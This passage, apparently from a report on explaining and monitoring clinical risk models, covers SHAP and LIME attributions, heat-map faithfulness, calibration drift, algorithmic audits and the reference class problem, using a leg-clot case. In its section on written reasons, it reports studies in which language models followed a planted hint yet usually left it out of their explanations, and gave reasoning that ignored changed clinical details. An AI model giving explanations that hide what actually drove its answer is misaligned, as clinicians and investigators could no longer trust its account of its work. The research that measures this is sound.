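In a linear model, the Shapley formula for each contribution reduces to the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) sets out. Suppose the model codes a positive D-dimer as 1 and a negative one as 0, half the reference patients tested positive, and the coefficient is 2.74. For a patient who tested negative, the contribution is 2.74 × (0 − 0.5), or −1.37. Adding −1.59 from the other inputs gives the whole difference of −2.96.

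On the probability scale, the effect credited to the D-dimer depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If the D-dimer comes first, it lowers the score from 19.0 to 5.6 per cent, a drop of 13.4 percentage points. If it comes after the other inputs, it lowers the score from 4.6 to 1.2 per cent, a drop of 3.4 points. If the other five inputs are treated as one block, the Shapley value is the average of the two drops, 8.4 points. An expert who says that the D-dimer "accounted for" part of a score therefore has to say which scale the figure is on.

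The attribution gives investigators a specific task, which is to compare the D-dimer entry with the laboratory's own record. If the laboratory reported a positive result, they can correct the entry and rerun the model. The log odds would then rise by 2.74 to −1.67 and the score to about 16 per cent, far above the threshold of 2 per cent. The investigators would have found a serious error in the model's input data.

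The attribution alone cannot reveal that error, because a true negative, a mislabelled blood sample and a program that fills in "negative" when a result is missing would all contribute −1.37. It also doesn't show that the relation the model learned holds for this patient. Someone who already takes blood thinners can have a clot and a negative D-dimer. A model with no input for blood thinners cannot allow for that, and their use would not appear in the attribution. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP values capture associations in the model, which need not be causes.

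The other five inputs include the clinician's view on whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. If the clinician had entered "yes" with a pulled muscle in mind, that opinion would have helped lower the score. The clinician might then have taken the low score as independent support for the same opinion.

Even the −1.37 depends on the reference group. If this patient is compared only with patients whose D-dimer was also negative, the D-dimer contributes nothing, and the other inputs account for the entire remaining difference. Both figures are correct, but a court that heard only one could easily misunderstand it.

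Attribution can reveal more to an investigator when a model has given too little weight to something a clinician would take seriously. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, describes a high-risk patient whom a model had rated as low-risk. LIME indicated that the model had given too much weight to a normal resting ECG and too little to a raised level of NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that can signal heart failure. The review suggests that the signal was absent from the model's training data, but LIME cannot establish that, so somebody would have to check.

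### Whether explanations match what the model computes

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output. It can be convincing to a doctor without being faithful.

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for explaining models that use tables of patient data, testing them on four public healthcare datasets. SHAP's contributions added up exactly to the random forest's scores. LIME matched the scores less closely, and its accuracy varied more from patient to patient. SHAP's exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Shapley values are defined so that they add up to the score. A method that credited the whole score to the patient's age would match it just as exactly.

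Tests of a heat map usually cover part of the image. If the map is faithful, covering the regions it highlights should change the model's output a good deal, and covering other regions should change it little. But a grey patch on a scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the patch itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) discusses this problem in a study of breast MRI. Another test scrambles the model's weights. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on what the model learned. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 124 imaging studies and found that standard test protocols were still scarce.

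Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied the hiding test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of up to 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. They compared the results with heat maps of the model's attention, the weight it gives internally to each part of the image. For three versions of Google's MedGemma and one general-purpose model, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.05. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The maps for these four models bore almost no relation to the patches that affected their answers. A fifth model had a positive correlation, but it barely used the image, since it gave the same answer 99.1 per cent of the time when the image was removed.

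Two conventional X-ray classifiers did better in the same study, producing heat maps that overlapped with radiologists' outlines of disease more than chance would predict. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore attributed the failure to the vision-language models' heat maps rather than the tests.

Overlap with a radiologist's outline does not prove that a heat map is faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a brain-scan dataset in which a model can predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heat map centred on the tumour would reassure a radiologist even if the model had relied partly on something else.

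Investigators also want to know whether a strange-looking explanation is a sign of a wrong output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions for each of two models. They trained both models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the better model's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists who marked the same findings. The maps passed the scrambling test, so they depended on what the models had learned, but they were still not good at exposing mistakes.

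To look for mistakes, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a detector based mainly on how far the score lay from its threshold. Adding it never raised the detector's chance of ranking a correct decision above a wrong one by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the better model's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half furthest above the threshold cut this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3 per cent.

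The maps were somewhat more useful for missed disease, the kind of error in the clot case. When the researchers refitted the detector with Stanford's own labelled cases, the maps added as much as five percentage points. A hospital would need many cases with known diagnoses to do the same, and it could also use those cases to check the model's accuracy directly.

### When explanations disagree

Two sound methods of explaining a model can give different reasons for the same score. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of liver disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and a third method, which shuffles one input across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest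 correlation between any two methods was 0.11.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that attribution methods often compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same answer. But this creates a difficulty in a legal dispute, because the hospital's expert could choose a method that ranks the clinician's entries highest, the developer could choose another, and neither would have miscalculated.

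Even a single method can give different explanations for the same score. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a credit model that refused a loan. Repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and applicant gave different main factors because the software used random samples. A hospital could therefore reproduce a score exactly but not the explanation the clinician saw, unless it had saved that explanation too. The clot case avoids this problem because its model is simple enough to allow an exact calculation of the explanation.

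Models that make the same predictions can still rank the inputs differently by importance. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models with matching predictions across 24 datasets from medicine and other fields. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs, the rankings clearly differed, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Thackshanaramana argues that counterfactual explanations would differ as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that retraining can also flip the ranking of closely correlated inputs. In heart data from the Framingham study, blood pressure ranked top in one of a group of models and near the bottom in others, according to *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026).

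Investigators can still explain what a particular model computed if they have that version. But if the developer has retrained the model since the patient's visit, an attribution from the new version is poor evidence about the old one. The findings also undermine any inference from "the model relied on the D-dimer" to "the D-dimer is the medical reason this patient was low-risk", since an equally good model might have relied on something else.

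### The written reasons of language models

Written reasons most resemble what MYCIN offered, but a language model can produce a fluent reason that had no part in its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from a medical exam dataset. Each model listed its reasoning steps and the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the words behind one step at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. This probably understates how much the reasons mattered, because a question may contain several clues that are each enough to support the answer.

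When researchers in the same study added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An investigator who read only the explanation would usually have missed the cause of the error.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" or altering the patient's age. Across the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9 per cent of these changes left the answer the same and were not mentioned in the reasoning. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, still reasoned about the acute kind. Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged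 the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. The fault is that the reasoning ignored details a doctor would expect it to address. Most of the eleven models were fairly small, so the figure may not hold for the strongest ones.

A model's explanation can be unfaithful even when its answer is correct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 exam questions, explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current testing. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal workings.

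### Validation instead of explanation

Opponents of compulsory explanation think it is the wrong requirement. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether explanation should be required and found no consensus and no trend over time. The opponent other authors cite most is the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first. London argues that doctors often do not know how a treatment works, and that rigorous testing is frequently a better guide than the theory behind it. A familiar example in this debate is paracetamol, whose mechanism is not fully understood. On this view, a hospital should ask for good evidence that the model works and worry much less about why it gave a particular score.

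Studies of clinicians give this view some support. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heat map. The neurosurgeons changed some decisions because of the heat map, and 31 per cent of those changes were for the worse. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

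Supporters of explanation reply that a drug that works in a trial will usually work in another hospital, but a diagnostic model may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite an eye-disease model that had beaten specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. A doctor who prescribes lithium also knows which considerations went into the decision and can choose not to prescribe it if the patient is unlike those in the trials, whereas a doctor given an unexplained score may not know which considerations went into it.

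The Thai example is an argument for validating a model in each hospital, which London's supporters could accept. The point about lithium is stronger. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians seldom use a score alone, and that many arguments for explanation wrongly assume they do. They oppose unexplained models that act on their own but see no general case against those that only advise. Their view seems right for everyday care, where the clinician has other evidence, but it is less helpful to an investigator who must account for one particular score.

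Suppose the hospital in the clot case had validated its model on 10,000 local patients. It would know whether the scores were well calibrated, but it would have no special reason to call the laboratory about this patient's D-dimer. An opponent of compulsory explanation could say that investigators should check all six entries anyway, which takes little time and needs no attribution. That is a good answer for six entries, but if a model uses several hundred, an attribution can suggest which to check first, even if another method would have suggested a different one.

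## The view that a score can be judged only across many patients

People who prefer validation to explanation check a model's accuracy across groups of patients. Babic and colleagues go further and argue that when a device gives a probability, only results from a group of patients can show that it is faulty. Suppose a device estimates an 80 per cent chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This one case can't show whether the device malfunctioned, because about 20 of every 100 patients with that score should be healthy even if the device works correctly.

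Babic and colleagues give the example of a faulty device that scores 100 patients at 80 per cent each, when only 30 have the disease. They do not calculate how unlikely this would be if the scores were right. If they were, and one patient's illness did not affect another's, the expected number of ill patients would be 100 × 0.8, or 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. The observed 30 is 12.5 standard deviations below the expected number, a gap that chance alone would essentially never produce.

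The score in the clot case was 1.2 per cent. If the model were sound, about 60 of 5,000 patients with that score would have a clot, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the hospital found 110, the excess would be 6.5 standard deviations, and something would be wrong with the scores, the inputs or the way the hospital counted clots.

A sample of 100 patients is too small for the test to be of much use. A sound model would leave 1.2 clots on average, and a model that gave everyone a score of half their true risk would leave 2.4. If the hospital treated four or more clots as a warning, a sound model would trigger it 3 per cent of the time, but the hospital would miss the faulty model nearly four times in five. The hospital would need about 800 such patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubled risk. In Yusufujiang and colleagues' data, about a quarter of patients scored below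 the threshold of 0.02, so a clinic that saw 600 patients with swollen legs a year would need more than five years to collect 800 who scored that low.

Passing the calibration test proves less about a model than failing it. About 19 per cent of the patients in those data had a clot, so a model that gave everyone a score of 19 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The test also cannot detect individual instability, which occurs when equally good models give the same patient very different scores.

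### What hospitals can monitor

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of patients who had the disease divided by the sum of all the scores. It works even if every patient has a different score. A ratio of 1 is ideal. If the scores add up to 60 and 110 patients had clots, the ratio is 1.83.

The ratio can hide errors that cancel out, so statisticians also fit the line

ln(observed odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(odds implied by the score).

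In a well-calibrated model, the intercept *a* is 0 and the calibration slope *b* is 1. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, patients scored 80 per cent would have a risk of 75 per cent, and patients scored 1.2 per cent would have a risk of 2.9 per cent. The high scores would be too high and the low scores too low, but the overall ratio could still be 1. The difference would matter for the patient in the clot case, because 2.9 per cent is above the threshold for a scan.

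*Toward universal representations of the living*, a 2026 review, recommends recalculating the slope and intercept regularly on recent patients. It cites models of acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients equally well while their calibration worsened. This can easily happen because if everyone's risk doubles, the order of the patients stays the same. A hospital would not notice the worsening if it tracked only the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without it.

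Calibration can also fail in only one group of patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, another 2026 review, therefore recommends that hospitals report calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity, language and other characteristics, and set a minimum standard for each group before using a model. Only one of the studies it covered reported subgroup results this way, and none had set a minimum standard.

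A model that was well calibrated when the hospital bought it may become less so over time. Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a clot clinic begins to take referrals from nursing homes. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the disease changes, so that the same six facts about a leg now imply a different risk. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study from 2025, lists new treatment protocols and new laboratory equipment among the causes of failing predictions. Someone tracing a harm therefore needs to know how well calibrated the model was in the months around the patient's visit, which an old validation study cannot show.

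A control chart can detect a small, lasting change sooner than separate monthly tests. A common type, CUSUM, adds up the excess over time. Suppose 1,000 patients a month each score 1.2 per cent, so the hospital expects 12 clots. It allows two extra for chance. Each month it adds any clots above 14 to a running total, or subtracts any shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes 15. Monthly counts of 17, 18, 16, 18 and 17 would not look alarming individually, because each is within two standard deviations of 12. But the running total goes 3, 7, 9, 13, 16, so the hospital investigates in the fifth month.

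The alarm level is hard to choose. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, applied CUSUM to simulated patients with 16 diseases to detect changes in the gap between groups' error rates. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease, so a level tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. Choosing a level would probably be no easier in real hospitals.

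Outcomes also take time to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 article on control charts for clinical AI, suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as survival to five days for a model that predicts survival to 30 days. Other methods need no outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes several that track changes in the inputs or in the spread of scores. If a program began to enter "negative" for every missing D-dimer, the share of negative results would jump at once, long before anyone counted clots. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that such indirect checks may miss drift that matters to patients. They may miss concept drift, for example, because the inputs can look the same as before.

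### The veterans' risk model

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a case of drift in the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. Its model estimates the probability that each of more than five million primary-care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, which is a forecast rather than a diagnosis. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the model to patient records from 2016 to 2020 and compared its scores with the patients' outcomes.

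Several of the organisation's programmes treat the top tenth of scores as high-risk. In that group, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3 per cent in 2016 to 14.3 per cent in 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the rise in the false positive rate led to 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic. The area under the curve stayed stable throughout, but the highest scores became miscalibrated.

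Their published averages are enough to calculate the observed-to-expected ratio. For scores from December 2016, 2017 and 2018, the average score and the share of patients who had an event were nearly the same, at 3.7 to 3.9 per cent, so the ratio was about 1. For December 2019, the average score was still 3.9 per cent, but only 3.1 per cent of patients had an event over the following months, as the pandemic began. The ratio fell to 0.8 and was about the same a year later. A hospital tracking this ratio would have seen the change once it had the first 90 days of outcomes.

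It is less clear that the model had become worse at identifying sick people. The programme always flags the top tenth, so when fewer patients have an event, more of the flags must be false. If the model had caught the same share of events as in 2016 and wrongly flagged the same share of everyone else, the drop in events alone would have reduced the predictive value to about 14.9 per cent, which is most of the decline. Kolla and colleagues also mention that quarantine measures can reduce hospital admissions, so some veterans may have been as ill as the model predicted but stayed at home. A calibration test shows that scores and recorded events no longer agree, but finding out which of the two has changed requires further investigation.

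### The medical algorithmic audit

Monitoring can show that a model has a fault without showing where it is. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, proposed a way to look for the fault. They distinguish an algorithmic error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. Auditors look for failure modes, preferably before anyone is hurt.

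The audit has five stages. The auditors first define what the model is for and what it should achieve. They then map the model and the clinical work around it, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks by severity and likelihood. Next they collect the documents, the data and, if possible, access to the model. They then test the model by examining its errors for common features, comparing subgroups, and trying to provoke failures with altered inputs. Finally they decide what to change, which may mean retraining the model, moving the threshold or withdrawing the tool. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. By reading its errors one by one, they found that it had missed an extremely obvious fracture, an error that an average would have concealed.

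The auditors rarely need the model's code. Liu and colleagues think auditors can learn nearly as much by submitting new cases and recording the outputs, and want developers to provide a way to do this. That would help the hospital in the clot case, since a company that guards its trade secrets might still allow this kind of testing.

Subgroup tests are the weakest part of the method. Small groups give imprecise results, and anyone who tests enough groups will find a difference by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat a bad result as tentative until it is confirmed in a larger sample. Good results can also mislead. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small. In their simulations, a tool for finding the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they had it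 examine the wrong inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and it gave no warning that it had failed.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. Auditors usually compare groups that the records already label, such as men and women. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses algorithms to search for unlabelled groups of medical images on which a model performs poorly. Repeated testing is another problem, because a hospital that runs a 5 per cent significance test every month has about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tries out tests that control the false-alarm rate however often the auditor checks the results. It concentrates on failures that affect at least 5 per cent of patients, so it could miss rarer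 ones.

Most hospitals do much less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a national sample in which 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), the checks are often manual, occasional and confined to averages, so many patients may be harmed before anyone notices that performance has declined. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update regulators every three months on changes in a device's performance and in how and where hospitals use it.

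Pooling patients from many hospitals would help when one hospital has too few. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a registry at the American College of Radiology that automatically collects results from some imaging tools. Its data can reveal trends sooner than a single hospital's could. But the pooled average might hide a fault in one hospital's input feed, so the registry's separate reports to each hospital are at least as useful as the pooled results.

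### Patients whose outcomes nobody learns

A hospital can run all these tests only if it knows who had the disease, and a threshold often prevents it from finding out. Only patients who score 2 per cent or more get an ultrasound, so the hospital has the poorest information about those who score lower, whose clots the model could have missed.

A faulty model can therefore look sound. Suppose that 110 of the 5,000 patients scored 1.2 per cent had a clot, but only half came back to the same hospital. The others went elsewhere, recovered without a diagnosis or died at home. The hospital would count 55 clots against an expected 60 and conclude that the scores were slightly too high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals do not routinely collect true diagnoses once a model is in use, and suggest using incident registers and feedback from users, with a clear warning about their limits.

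Supporters of group testing have several remedies. A hospital could find many of the missing clots by telephoning patients after three months or linking its records with those of other hospitals. It could also check the scan results of patients just above the threshold, all of whom get a scan. If those who score between 2 and 3 per cent have nearly twice as many clots as expected, the scores just below 2 per cent are probably too low as well. But this second check would not reveal a data fault that gives high-risk patients scores far below the threshold.

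The most reliable remedy is to scan a random sample of patients who score below the threshold. By the hospital's own valuation, scanning 1,000 patients with a score of 1.2 per cent would be a net loss equal to 400 needless scans. It seems reasonable to accept that loss to find out whether the model works, particularly if several hospitals share the loss. However, an ultrasound of the leg is nearly harmless, and random testing would be much harder to defend if the test were a biopsy.

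### When treatment changes the outcome

For patients who score above the threshold, the outcome may be known but changed by treatment. If a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis and prompt treatment prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that the more harm a model prevents, the worse it will appear to perform.

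Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the model, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would have the event. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 24 of the 40 events.

| | Without the model's effect | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 16 |
| Events among the other 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
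| Sensitivity | 67 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Negative predictive value | 97.8 per cent | 97.8 per cent |

In one of Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points while the model stayed the same. The recorded sensitivity and positive predictive value differed from their true values by about 40 and 65 per cent, respectively. A hospital that trusted these figures might stop using a tool that was saving lives.

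A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the scores of randomly chosen patients from their doctors. This allows a fair comparison with other patients, but once doctors rely on the model, hiding a score may put the patient at risk. Tracking whether patients do better overall avoids that risk but is weak evidence about the model, because a lack of improvement may only mean that doctors ignore the model or have no good treatment to offer.

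Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. They multiply the average effect of the treatment on the patients who received it by the share of patients treated, and compare the result before and after the model's introduction. In the example, the model prevented 24 events per 1,000 patients and flagged one patient in ten, so the correction is 0.024 / 0.1, or 24 percentage points. Adding this to the recorded predictive value of 16 per cent gives the true value of 40 per cent. The method recovered the correct figures in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. No test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

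It also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In the clot case, the clinician saw a low score and may have found it reassuring, so the model could have changed the care of a patient it never flagged. The negative predictive value could then also be distorted. The problem is smaller, though, for a model that detects a disease already present. If a scan finds a clot in a patient's leg, the clot stays in the count even after treatment.

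### What the group can tell one patient

A family that asks why the patient in the clot case went home will not be satisfied to hear that the scores were right on average. The argument about the 80 per cent score is correct, but it applies only to a probability that a model calculated from correct data. A wrong D-dimer entry shows up in a single patient's records. The false negative that HeartFlow traced to an analyst also came to light through one patient, though that result was a measurement that a later scan could contradict.

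Even the outcome is some evidence that a patient's score was faulty. Suppose a data fault makes the score ten times too low for 1 in 20 of the patients scored 1.2 per cent. Of 1,000 such patients, about 6 of the 50 with faulty scores have a clot, as do about 11 of the 950 with sound scores. The clot therefore raises the chance that this patient's score was faulty from 5 per cent to about a third, which is enough reason to check the inputs. The rate of 1 in 20 is invented, and a hospital would have to check many patients to learn the real one. The clot is not evidence of a fault that affects everyone, because a hospital with thousands of patients will see some missed clots even if the model is sound.

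Hospitals can also combine the two kinds of inquiry. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a blame-free review of individual cases that preserves the evidence and then classifies what triggered the problem, how it arose, how it affected the patient's care and what should change. Two clinicians who separately applied the scheme to five illustrative cases agreed on all 20 classifications, an encouraging result from a very small test. Joyce and colleagues report that Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, adds an AI marker to its ordinary safety reports. A specialist reviewer joins the investigation of each marked case, and a dashboard counts the cases for each tool so that a run of similar cases can prompt a wider check.

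A result from the group can help explain the single case, depending on how the fault is spread across patients. Suppose again that 110 of the 5,000 patients had a clot. If the model underestimated everyone equally, the right score for each of them was 2.2 per cent, which is above the threshold, so under the hospital's rule the patient in the clot case should have had an ultrasound. But the same total could arise if 500 patients whose blood results never reached the model had a risk of 11.2 per cent, and the other 4,500 really had a risk of 1.2 per cent. The patient's score would then be far too low if their blood result was missing, and correct otherwise.

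## Can one patient's score be shown to be wrong?

A diagnostic score is harder to check than a temperature reading. Anyone who doubts the reading can take it again with a better thermometer, but no instrument measures a patient's risk. The patient in the clot case either had a clot in the leg that day or did not, and neither outcome can be compared directly with a score of 1.2 per cent. Several statisticians doubt that a true figure exists. Investigators can still show that a score was wrong in the narrower sense that the model should have given a different score, or none, for this patient's real data.

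### The reference class problem

Among the 6,087 patients in Yusufujiang and colleagues' data, 19 per cent had a clot. The rate was 16 per cent among women, 38 per cent among patients with cancer and 3 per cent among patients with a negative D-dimer. A woman in the data with active cancer and a negative D-dimer belongs to all these groups, so her risk depends on which one the doctor looks up. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

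The logician John Venn described this problem in 1866, writing that "every individual thing or event has an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to any number of classes (quoted in Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*). The mathematician Richard von Mises later called it "total nonsense" to pick out one value as a person's risk.

The natural way to choose a comparison group is to match patients on everything known about the patient, but each added fact leaves fewer patients to compare. A model with six inputs uses only some of this information and ignores recent surgery, for example. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks whether the frequency of the outcome in the group would settle at a stable "deep" risk as facts were added. There is little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect, because the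 group eventually contains only the patient and the frequency can then only be 0 or 100 per cent.

Dawid also tries starting from the individual forecasts, requiring them to match the observed frequency in every group that anyone could pick out with the same information. Over an endless series of patients, any two forecasters who pass this test must come to agree. But either could change the forecasts for a finite number of patients and still pass, so even this strict test does not determine one person's risk.

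Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a method of prediction, even in a casino. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds by using more information about the same wheels. On this view, 1.2 per cent is the risk given six facts and one model. That seems right. An expert who testifies in court that the patient's real risk was 8 per cent is using another model or another group, and should say which.

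### Chance and uncertainty about the model

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) separates chance in the outcome from uncertainty about the model. Even with the best possible model, two patients with identical inputs may differ in whether they have the disease. Uncertainty about the model arises because its developers could have used different patients, methods or measurements, which would have given the same patient a different score.

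To measure the difference, they built models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from six inputs, including age, tumour size and a blood marker. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven in Belgium for testing, and trained the models on large synthetic datasets that imitated real records. They combined 33 modelling choices, six ways of handling the measurements and missing data, and three source hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, which gave 594 recipes for building a model. They ran each recipe on 100 random training samples, producing 59,400 models, and repeated this for three sample sizes.

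Each model scored the same 100 patients. The table gives the average width of the range containing the middle 95 per cent of a patient's scores. It also gives the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's score was above a threshold of 0.1.

| Training patients | Range, only the sample varies | Range, everything varies | Dissenting models, only the sample varies | Dissenting models, everything varies |
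|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1 per cent | 11 per cent |

With 10,000 patients, varying both the sample and the recipe made the average range of a patient's scores almost ten times as wide as varying the sample alone. For one patient, the range covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1, even though the average area under the curve was 0.93, which is very good. More data hardly narrowed the ranges. A developer who looked only at the effect of sampling would think that 10,000 patients had nearly solved the problem.

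The models behind the 0.39 were not equally good. Their areas under the curve ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some had no clinical value, so a careful hospital would have rejected them. Cancer was also common in this group, at 37 per cent, which widens the ranges. But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six inputs, and they think they probably understated the uncertainty.

Stern describes a comparison that is cleaner in this respect. Lemeshow and colleagues applied two intensive care models with similar calibration and discrimination to 11,320 patients. The average predicted risks of death differed by only one percentage point, but the two scores differed by more than 20 points for 19.8 per cent of patients. The models had 12 and 13 inputs and shared only three.

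### Five scores for one leg

Yusufujiang and colleagues used the same six inputs and the same patients, and changed only the method. The table shows the score each of five models gave one patient, and how each model performed on all patients at the threshold of 0.02.

| Model | This patient's score | Share of clots at or above 0.02 | Share of clot-free patients below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.011 | 98 per cent | 31 per cent |
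| Neural network | 0.012 | 82 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Ridge regression | 0.028 | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Random forest | 0.00 | 81 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Support vector machine | 0.10 | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |

This patient would get an ultrasound under two of the models but not under the other three. This split tells us little about the patient, because the two models favouring a scan, ridge regression and the support vector machine, gave no patient a score below 0.02 and so would have led to a scan for everyone. The random forest and the support vector machine were also poorly calibrated. The remaining two models gave this patient nearly the same score, 0.011 and 0.012.

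Even so, the neural network's lowest scores were too low on average, unless the published figures contain a mistake. Yusufujiang and colleagues judged the network well calibrated from its plot, but their published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 3,900 patients scored below 0.02. If those scores were accurate, fewer than 78 of these patients should have had a clot, but about 206 did. The logistic regression put about 1,550 patients below 0.02, and 23 of them had a clot, which is consistent with their scores. Its 0.011 is therefore better supported than the network's 0.012, although the two numbers are practically the same.

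### Settling a disagreement with data

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this kind of count into a general method. If two models disagree widely about many people, a developer can find a large group for which their average predictions differ and count the outcomes in that group. The result must differ from at least one model's average prediction. The developer corrects that model for the group and looks for another disagreement. Roth and colleagues prove that after a limited number of rounds the two models agree about almost everyone.

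The method can bring models into agreement, but it does not guarantee that their scores are true. Suppose it rains on half of all days. We cannot tell from past weather records whether each day had a 50 per cent chance of rain, or whether half the days, scattered at random, were certain to be wet. The models also still disagree about a few people, perhaps 1 per cent. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt. For a patient with a swollen leg, that could mean an ultrasound whenever two good models give scores on opposite sides of 0.02. This would cost little, but a hospital with only one model cannot identify these patients.

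### Measuring individual instability

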